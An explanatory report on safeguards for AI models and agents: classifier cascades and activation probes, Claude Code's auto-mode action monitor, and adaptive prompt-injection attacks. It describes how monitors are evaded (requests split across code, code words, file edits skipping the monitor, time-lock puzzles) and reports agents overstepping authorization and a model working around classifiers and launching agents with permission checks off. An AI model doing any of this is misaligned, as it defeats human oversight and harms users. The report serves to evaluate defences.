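*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across a long piece of code and have the model reassemble it, so no part of the prompt looked harmful. They could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that never saw the question.

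The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It increased the compute needed for the safeguards by 50%, so the researchers added a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. This first stage checks every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Because the first stage never refuses anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

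The final version uses an activation probe as the first stage. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds them up:

score = w · activations + b

The model has already computed the activations, so using them takes almost no extra computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

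Training a probe like this is difficult because each example has one label for the whole conversation, but the probe must score every token. If two conversations start with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the score for their shared beginning towards 50%. The researchers therefore gave much more weight in training to tokens with high scores, so the probe is barely penalized for a low score on a harmless beginning. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from triggering an alarm.

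If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination worked better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% to the classifier.

The next table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

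| Design | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

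The clearest result is the reduction in extra computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of the computing needed to run the model for the final system. The gain in security is less certain. Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the first design's rate, but the difference could be partly luck. They spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

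Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop must come from something other than the new design, probably different rules and thresholds, because the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in the newer tests.

### Monitors on current models

Anthropic's more recent models have separate classifiers for different dangers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when the biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

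In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble dangerous ones, and calls these requests the safety margin. It set a larger margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After someone reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that technique. It kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, which is more capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

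Other companies use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's systems first check whether a conversation touches on a dangerous subject, such as biology, with a classifier that uses little compute, and run a more compute-intensive one only if it does.

These classifiers look for forbidden subjects, so they are little help when an agent deletes the wrong files. Whether a deletion is acceptable depends on what the user asked for, and a monitor for agents therefore has to judge whether the user authorized the action.

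### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced such a monitor in March 2026 as part of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that replaces most requests for the user's approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A project's settings file, which a stranger may have written, cannot switch auto mode on.

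A tool call passes through the following steps:

1. **Allow rules.** Fixed rules let through tools that only read or search, and commands the user has approved in narrow terms. They also let the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review such edits with version control, software that records every change.
2. **A fast filter.** All other calls go to a language model, at first Claude Sonnet 4.6. They include shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. The model answers only whether to block the call, and its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
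3. **A reasoning stage.** If the filter flags a call, the same model considers the same input again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Only the last instruction changes, so the system can reuse most of the earlier computation.
4. **The response.** If the second answer is also to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the user takes over. If no user is present, the program stops.

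The monitor's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Narrow exceptions allow actions such as installing software the project already lists. Organizations can change these rules and specify which servers and services are their own. By default, the monitor treats only the code repository the agent is working in as trusted.

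The instructions also require the monitor to judge what a script does when the agent writes one and then runs it. This addresses the weakness of command lists, which approve `python` whatever the script contains. Anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question.

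Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents. A monitor watching only the second agent would treat the first agent's instruction as a request from the user, and everything that followed from it as authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent issues it, while the monitor can still compare it with the user's own words. It checks the second agent's actions again before returning the results to the first agent.

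### Why the monitor sees so little

In auto mode, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results or the agent's prose, so that neither can affect its decisions.

Anthropic argues that the missing text is rarely necessary. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The monitor never sees the file, but it can still block the call because the call sends passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned.

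Anthropic also tested showing the monitor different parts of the record. When the monitor could read tool results and the agent's prose, it did worse on real cases where the agent had taken too much initiative, perhaps because the longer record was harder to follow and included the agent's own account of its actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The monitor therefore needs the user's messages to distinguish a dangerous command from the same command run at the user's request.

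The drawback is that the monitor can't check facts the agent has looked up, such as whose job a job number refers to. Anthropic has since supplied some other facts directly. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor's input now shows which files have changed, and before the agent publishes code, the input shows whether the destination is public or private. The surrounding program obtains these facts, so the monitor doesn't depend on the agent's description of them.

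### Anthropic's tests of auto mode

Anthropic tested the monitor in March on three sets of actions:

- 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents;
- 52 real cases of excess initiative, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards;
- 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

| | False positives, real calls | Misses, excess initiative | Misses, synthetic leaks |
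|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage corrects about 95% of the filter's false alarms. It also lets through about one in nine of the dangerous actions the filter flagged, so the miss rate on excess initiative rises from 6.6% to 17%. A developer who cared only about misses would use the filter alone and accept that it blocks one in twelve harmless calls.

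The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses out of 52 cases. The usual confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%, assuming the 52 cases are typical. But people noticed all 52, and monitors may also find it harder to detect the excess initiative that people miss. The figure for leaks comes from a much larger set, but a model's synthetic attempts may differ from the leaks that occur in practice.

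In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The monitor treated the request as permission, although the user had said nothing about overwriting history. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

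Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good. The problem is hard to fix because people rarely spell out everything they want. A monitor that accepted only explicit permission would block much ordinary work, and one that accepts implied permission has to decide how far that permission extends. Anthropic later removed this decision for data leaks, which the monitor is supposed to refuse even when the user appears to have agreed.

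### A stress test with 253 ambiguous actions

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks designed to make authorization difficult to judge. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. Some requests named an exact target. Some were vague, such as a remark that a job "could use attention", and others covered a range of targets, only some of which belonged to the user. Each request had a fixed list of the targets the user had authorized.

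Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another language model compared each action with the list of authorized targets and classified 142 as unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, a miss rate of 81%. A person who checked 50 of the classifications agreed with 44.

The fixed rules caused part of the failure. When the command for a task was unavailable, the agent instead edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects, which had the same effect. It did this because the edit worked, not to evade the monitor. These files were in the project folder, where auto mode allows every edit without consulting the monitor. As a result, the monitor never checked 51 unsafe actions, 44% of all the misses.

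| | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | Harmless actions blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 | 19.8% |
| The 160 actions the monitor judged | 64 of 91 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 | 31.9% |

The monitor also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged. One likely reason is that it had no access to the tool results, which showed who owned each job or branch. It was stricter when the request concerned shared or production systems: auto mode's miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, so many of the extra actions it flagged were harmless.

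Overall, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission checks. Most of this small gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the monitor stopped some unauthorized restarts in production.

As Ji and colleagues stress, their 81% does not show that Anthropic's 17% is wrong. Anthropic measured how often the monitor missed an agent accidentally overstepping during Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side and counted any action on an unauthorized target as unsafe, even cancelling a minor test job. Their figure also includes edits that bypassed the monitor, whereas Anthropic's covers only the monitor's decisions.

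A miss rate therefore depends on the set of dangerous actions used to measure it. An organization whose agents mostly write code in their own folders may see a rate closer to Anthropic's figure. One that lets agents clean up shared systems on vague instructions will probably see a higher one, although Anthropic has changed the monitor since this test, partly in response to attacks that outside testers found.

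### Why most alarms can be false

Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then

p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, a million actions include 100 dangerous ones. A monitor with auto mode's published error rates, 17% misses and 0.4% false positives, would catch 83 of those and also block about 4,000 of the 999,900 safe actions. Only about 2% of its alarms (83 of roughly 4,083) would be correct.

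| Dangerous actions | Correct alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% |

Catching more of the dangerous actions would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor missed none, only 2.4% of the alarms in the first row would be correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.008%, one fiftieth of its current value. In the stress test, more than half of all actions were unsafe, and 27 of the 49 alarms were correct despite the much higher false positive rate.

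The monitor is still useful when most of its alarms are false. In the example, it reduces the dangerous actions that take effect from 100 to 17. Whether this is worth 4,000 false alarms depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If a person had to review every alarm, they would see about 48 false alarms for every real one and would probably start approving actions without reading them. Auto mode avoids much of this by telling the agent to try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt. Fable 5 switches to a weaker model, which likewise makes a false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal would.

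The same arithmetic applies to reports from users. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an analysis at the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. False alarms alone could produce that rate. If a session contains 26 harmless calls that each have a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁶, or about 10%. Anthropic presents the Gusto figure as evidence that the monitor is useful, but finding out how many blocks were justified requires examining the blocked actions.

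### The invoice under a learned monitor

A conversation classifier has no basis for flagging the request "Please pay the invoice that arrived today", because paying bills is not a forbidden subject. A detector of injected text might recognize a hidden instruction to forward the inbox, but it is much less likely to catch a believable invoice with the wrong account number, because that invoice contains no instruction.

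A monitor like the one in auto mode would see the user's request and the agent's tool calls, but not the email. If the agent obeyed the hidden instruction, the monitor would see a call sending the inbox to a stranger when the user had asked only for a payment. This is an easy case, and the monitor would probably block the call.

The payment itself is much harder to judge. Whether the invoice is genuine or forged, the monitor sees a payment call with an account number and an amount, neither of which the user mentioned. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the monitor has no evidence that distinguishes the two cases. Under auto mode's strict rule about details the agent has chosen, the monitor should block both payments and leave the user to decide. If it treats the user's request as permission to pay whatever the invoice specifies, it allows both.

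If a developer let the monitor read the email, it might notice an odd sender or a sudden change of bank details, but the fraudster would be writing part of the monitor's input. A safer design would have the surrounding program look up the account number in the supplier database and give the monitor the result, as Anthropic does with the status of files. But a fixed rule could then use that result just as well as the monitor could.

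The monitor is more useful in the case of the agent that renews a subscription without being asked. The payment rules allow the renewal because the supplier is known and the amount is modest. A monitor that compares the renewal with the user's request could distinguish paying an existing invoice from entering into a new contract. Its published errors suggest that it might fail here too, by treating permission to pay the supplier's bill as permission to renew.

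## How each kind fares against attackers who adapt

The error rates published for auto mode come from ordinary work, accidents and synthetic leaks. Real attackers can find out which guardrail they face, try an attack, and change it if it fails. Researchers call attackers who do this adaptive. A guardrail that stops every attack in a fixed set can still do badly against them.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

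Benchmark attacks, such as AgentDojo's injections, are usually older than the defences tested against them, and developers often train their defences on similar attacks. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they surveyed used automated search to find effective wording, while developers still tested their defences mainly on hand-written templates. They say this creates a "false sense of security".

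In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had found rates near zero for most. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. In every method, a program or a person proposes an input, scores how well it did, and uses the score to produce a better one.

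Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Cryptographers also assume that the attacker knows a cipher's design, so that its security doesn't depend on keeping the design secret. By this standard, a defence is broken if an attacker can defeat it with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. Many attackers wouldn't go to that trouble, so the results measure the strength of a defence rather than how often someone will defeat it in practice.

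Automated search is not enough for a thorough test. On a selected set of cases, it succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition collectively succeeded every time. The competition had more than 500 entrants, so these figures don't compare one person with one program, but a real product may face just as many people.

Only four of the twelve defences were stand-alone detectors. The others changed the agent's prompt, trained the agent's own model to resist attacks, or ran a test meant to be hidden from the attacker. None of the twelve was a fixed policy on tool calls, so the results are not direct evidence about systems such as Progent or FIDES. Nasr and colleagues attribute the detectors' failures to the overlap between harmful and harmless text. Many successful injections resemble ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many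 real notes. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A test with adaptive attackers can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is sound. If the attacks fail, the result is stronger evidence for the defence the harder the testers tried to break it.

### What the attacker has to find

To get past a learned monitor, an attacker needs one input that the monitor misjudges. The attacker can keep the same goal and change the wording, and there are far too many possible wordings for a developer to test. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applied formal verification, which proves properties mathematically instead of sampling inputs, to classifiers built on three language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every classifier provably misjudged harmful content in some regions of its model's internal numbers, though finding such a region doesn't immediately give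 an attacker a sentence to use.

Feedback makes it easier for an attacker to find inputs that the monitor misjudges. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can calculate which changes lower its score. One who sees only the score can still tell whether a change helped, but one who only finds out whether the attack worked learns much less from each failure. Developers can therefore slow attackers down by keeping scores private, although the monitor will still misjudge the same inputs.

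Better wording may persuade an agent to attempt a forbidden call, but a content-blind rule still blocks it. The attacker can still cause harm through steps the rule permits, as when an advertisement leads a computer-use agent down a branch that its program already contains. A wrong label can also help the attacker, because it makes a correct rule treat hostile data as trusted. Otherwise, the attacker needs a flaw in the code that enforces the rule. Learned monitors also depend on such code, as the programming error in the code around Anthropic's first classifiers showed.

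Suppose an assistant may pay only accounts in the supplier database. Rewriting the invoice won't help a fraudster get around this rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the wording. The fraudster would do better to get a false account number into the database. If the only guardrail is a monitor that reads the invoice, each rewrite gives the fraudster another chance to get it past the monitor.

A fixed rule also gives the same answer to the same call every time, provided the labels and other facts it uses haven't changed. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked call, but can keep using a gap until a developer forbids the call, which closes that gap for certain. Retraining a monitor can make a whole family of attacks less likely to succeed, but may also make the monitor miss other attacks that it used to catch.

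Many rule-based systems include a part that isn't a fixed rule, such as a model that proposes the policy or a person who endorses data. Narisetty and colleagues propose a test protocol that covers these parts too and assumes the attacker knows the policy. The attacker optimizes text against the deployed guardrail, tries to falsify the origin of data, tries to deceive the person who endorses it, and searches for side channels. They would also count how often the system asks for endorsement, since each request gives an attacker another chance to deceive someone. They note that the designers of several systems have tested their own work against adaptive attacks, but that nobody has yet run one standard, independent test across all of them.

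### Auto mode under attack

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. The testers ran each scenario ten times, using attacks tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

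| Agent | Attack success without permission checks | Attack success with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The first row is weak evidence for the monitor because the Claude models themselves resisted nearly every attack, leaving it almost nothing to stop. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes. For Codex, the percentages correspond to 137 successes without checks and 42 with OpenAI's automated review, so the review had many more attacks to stop. OpenAI has since updated that review. Both agents used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the protections in the companies' own browser tools.

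The testers also didn't tune their attacks on auto mode. The zero result shows that attacks developed against one Claude model failed on newer ones with a monitor in front of them. An adaptive attacker would develop attacks against the newer models and the monitor together.

Anthropic also worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the monitor had missed, and Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

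Across the shared and hidden attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The two changes on the hidden set roughly account for this drop. Half of 12% is 6%, and 2% of the remaining 88% adds almost 2%. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

The improvement on hidden attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it had received. But Apollo apparently ran the same hidden attacks on both versions, so the retest doesn't show what a team would find if it studied the stronger monitor for new weaknesses.

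Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says defeats auto mode 80% of the time, based on a small number of runs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives a range of 60% to 80%, with three successes in five runs for the primary test. Five runs are far too few for a reliable rate, but three successes are enough to show that Trajectory Labs' result of zero successful attacks doesn't extend to attacks designed for auto mode. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, which limits the damage when the monitor is wrong.

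Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark. It also reports that during Anthropic's internal use, with no attacker involved, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. It did these things to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

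### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attacker reaches an even chance of success after 69 attempts if p is 1%, and after 693 if p is 0.1%. To keep the overall chance below 1% over a thousand attempts, a defence would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 0.001% per attempt.

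Results for two older Claude models show how far real attempts can depart from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

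| Model | Attempts | Success if attempts were independent | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 4.7% can combine scenarios where an attack often works with others where it almost never does. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the first group but add little in the second.

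This could explain the figures for Opus 4.5. If 37% of the scenarios are immune and each attempt on the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the expected success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34.1% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that any scenario was immune.

An attacker who learns from failures can also succeed more often than the formula implies. The defender can respond too, for example by blocking an account after several suspicious requests. Auto mode hands control to the user after repeated blocks, which limits how often an attacker can retry an injection in one session but doesn't prevent them from trying other users.

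For an attacker with many targets, the expected number of successes matters more than the chance of at least one. If each of k attempts succeeds with probability p, the expected number is k × p, whether or not the attempts are independent. If one hostile email in a thousand works, an attacker who emails 50,000 assistants can expect about 50 successes.

Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. None succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios. If attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.13% chance of success, and 100 attempts would have about a 13% chance of at least one success. The results for the older models suggest that this calculation overstates how much repetition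 helps on a fixed benchmark, but an attacker who adapts could still do better.

### An adaptive attack on Progent

There is much less evidence on fixed rules. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, the system that applies rules to tool calls and their arguments, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting. They left out the travel setting because the model kept getting stuck in long loops.

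The adaptive attack targeted the model that proposes changes to Progent's policy. Each injection presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to try to get the model to extend the agent's permissions. Qwen2.5-7B also proposed the policy changes, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o for this. The percentages are averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
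|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack, attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office, attack success | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stopped most of the standard attacks, and the average success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% when the attack was adapted to it. This is odd, because designing an attack for a particular defence should make it stronger. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the milder wording meant for the policy model also made the agent less likely to obey. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

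The numbers behind the averages are small. In banking, successful attacks rose from about 4 to 8 out of 216 attempts, and in Slack they fell from about 13 to 5 out of 120. The undefended agent already resisted the attacks in the office tasks, so those tasks lower every average without providing evidence about Progent. Without them, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%. The three runs repeated the same cases with randomness in the agent's output turned off, so their close agreement shows that the experiment is reproducible, but not that other attacks would fail.

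This agent completed 45% of its tasks under attack with no defence, but only 26% with Progent under the adaptive attack. Almost all of that drop also occurred with Progent under the standard attack. The defended runs needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write and update the policy. The Progent paper reports that utility hardly changed in tests with GPT-4o, so a small model may be particularly bad at working under such rules or at writing them.

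Narisetty and colleagues say their results are consistent with fixed rules being harder to defeat than detectors, but don't establish it. They tested one defence, one weak agent and one hand-written style of attack. They did not use automated optimization or try to cause harm using only actions that Progent permits. The second omission matters more for a system of fixed rules, because an attack that uses only permitted actions doesn't have to defeat the rules. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building agent security tools based on deterministic enforcement, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

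The Progent paper reported similar rates, roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, for its own adaptive attacks on the policy model. The two sets of results support each other on that weakness. Nobody has yet attacked Progent with nearly as much effort as Nasr and colleagues put into attacking the twelve other defences.

### Can any filter catch everything?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter could ever be perfect. They point out that a model can write programs, and that a filter may have to judge what a program will do. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for this. It states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

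*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines an exact filter as one that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. It shows that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. This is because an exact filter would itself be such an algorithm, and any such algorithm could serve as the filter. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is not. Any filter that blocks all of those harmful programs must therefore also block infinitely many harmless ones.

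These theorems are weaker in practice than they may seem. Real models produce outputs of limited length, and for any such limit a complete list of the forbidden texts would be an exact filter, though nobody could compile one. A filter that makes infinitely many errors can also make them extremely rarely, so the theorem puts no lower limit on a filter's average error rate.

Unfortunately, a low average error rate doesn't protect against someone who looks for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower limit on the expected loss per use:

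expected loss ≥ α × σ × λ

The expected loss per use is at least ασλ, where α is the probability that the user is an attacker, σ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss that this causes. If one use in a thousand is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least €50,000, the expected loss is at least €5 per use. This lower bound doesn't depend on how accurate the filter is on everyone else's requests.

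Glukhov and colleagues have a second argument that also works for outputs of limited length. Suppose a user can have the model write its answer in any reversible code that only the user knows how to reverse, and that an encoded forbidden answer still counts as forbidden. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden answer, so a filter that sees only the output must block everything or permit everything. The argument assumes that the model can apply any code without mistakes. It doesn't cover a filter that sees the user's request together with the answer, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, or one that reads the model's internal activations.

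Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, a way to encrypt a message so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computation. One such puzzle requires the value of

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can calculate this quickly. Anyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square a number t times in a row, and extra processors don't help. With a suitable t, the model has time to open the message and the filter doesn't. Ball and colleagues prove that a prompt can hide such a message so well that a fast filter cannot distinguish it from a harmless prompt.

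The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message among them. It also requires a model that recognizes the hidden puzzle, solves it and acts on the result. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and admit that its behaviour is contrived. They have therefore proved that a fast external filter cannot protect some models, but not that today's models are among them. Further theorems cover slower, more powerful filters, but assume that the model shares a secret key with the attacker or has published a key that the attacker can use.

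They also prove that an output filter can fail to recognize a harmful answer, even if it runs for longer than the model, if harmfulness is hard enough to determine. They choose both the model and the definition of harm for this proof, so it doesn't show that any familiar kind of harm is that hard to recognize.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters with no access to the model's internals. Anthropic's activation probes have that access, so their theorems don't apply to the probes, but this isn't evidence that the probes are hard to evade. A filter as capable as the model would also avoid the limit on fast filters. Ball and colleagues object that a developer could use such a filter in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe.

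A hidden instruction can do damage through an agent's tools only when it leads to a tool call. Amer and colleagues prove that any policy that forbids a specified set of actions has an exact monitor, provided the monitor observes every action and can stop it. The monitor only has to check whether the next action is in the set, so it can be far simpler than the agent. A rule against payments to unknown accounts therefore works however well an attacker has hidden the instruction.

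This guarantee covers only the actions on the list. Glukhov and colleagues show that a user can obtain something forbidden by asking for harmless parts in separate conversations, if the user knows how to combine them. They note that tools could similarly combine an agent's permitted outputs. They advise treating the problem as one of computer security and controlling which users and data sources may access which tools. That limits the parts an attacker can obtain, but somebody still has to work out which combinations of permitted actions are dangerous.

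## Legitimate work blocked and harms each kind cannot see

A deterministic guardrail that bans an action works however an attacker words an instruction, but it also blocks anyone who needs that action for legitimate work. Learned monitors block legitimate work too, usually because it resembles something dangerous. Each kind also misses some harms because it never receives the information that would reveal them.

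### Two meeting requests

Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. Suppose two such emails arrive from strangers. One proposes a call about a new order, and the other is a fake that would put a phishing link in the calendar entry.

A content-blind rule uses the same facts in both cases, a call to the calendar tool with text from an unknown outside sender. Because the rule is deterministic, it has to allow both, block both or ask the user about both. The developer can add a fact, such as whether the sender is in the address book. Colleagues' requests then go through, but the new customer's request is still treated like the fake. A ban on links in calendar entries would stop the fake, but it would also block most invitations to video calls.

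Content-blind rules most hinder legitimate tasks in which the agent acts on what it reads, because the values it needs come from a source the rules treat as untrusted. A learned monitor that reads the agent's emails might block a fake request and allow a genuine one, but its mistakes depend on wording that the attacker chooses.

### AgentDyn's changing tasks

Most benchmarks contain few tasks that make the agent revise its plan along the way. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 among AgentDojo's 97. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such revision, covering shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. These tasks are also longer than AgentDojo's, at 7.1 steps on average compared with 3.5, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20.

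Every task includes at least one helpful instruction from someone other than the user. For example, a bank holds any payment above $500 until the agent enters a one-time password, which the bank sends to the user's inbox. The agent has to follow the bank's instruction to open the email and copy the code. An agent whose defence ignores all instructions in outside data can't finish this task, though the same defence wouldn't lower its score on a benchmark without such messages. The attacks appear in places where a stranger could plausibly write, such as an advertisement on a web page.

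The table shows seven of the ten defences that Li and colleagues tested. The first three are detectors that scan tool results for injections, and the other four restrict what the agent can do.

| Defence | GPT-4o: utility, no attack | GPT-4o: utility under attack | GPT-4o: attack success | Claude Sonnet 4.5: utility, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 71.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
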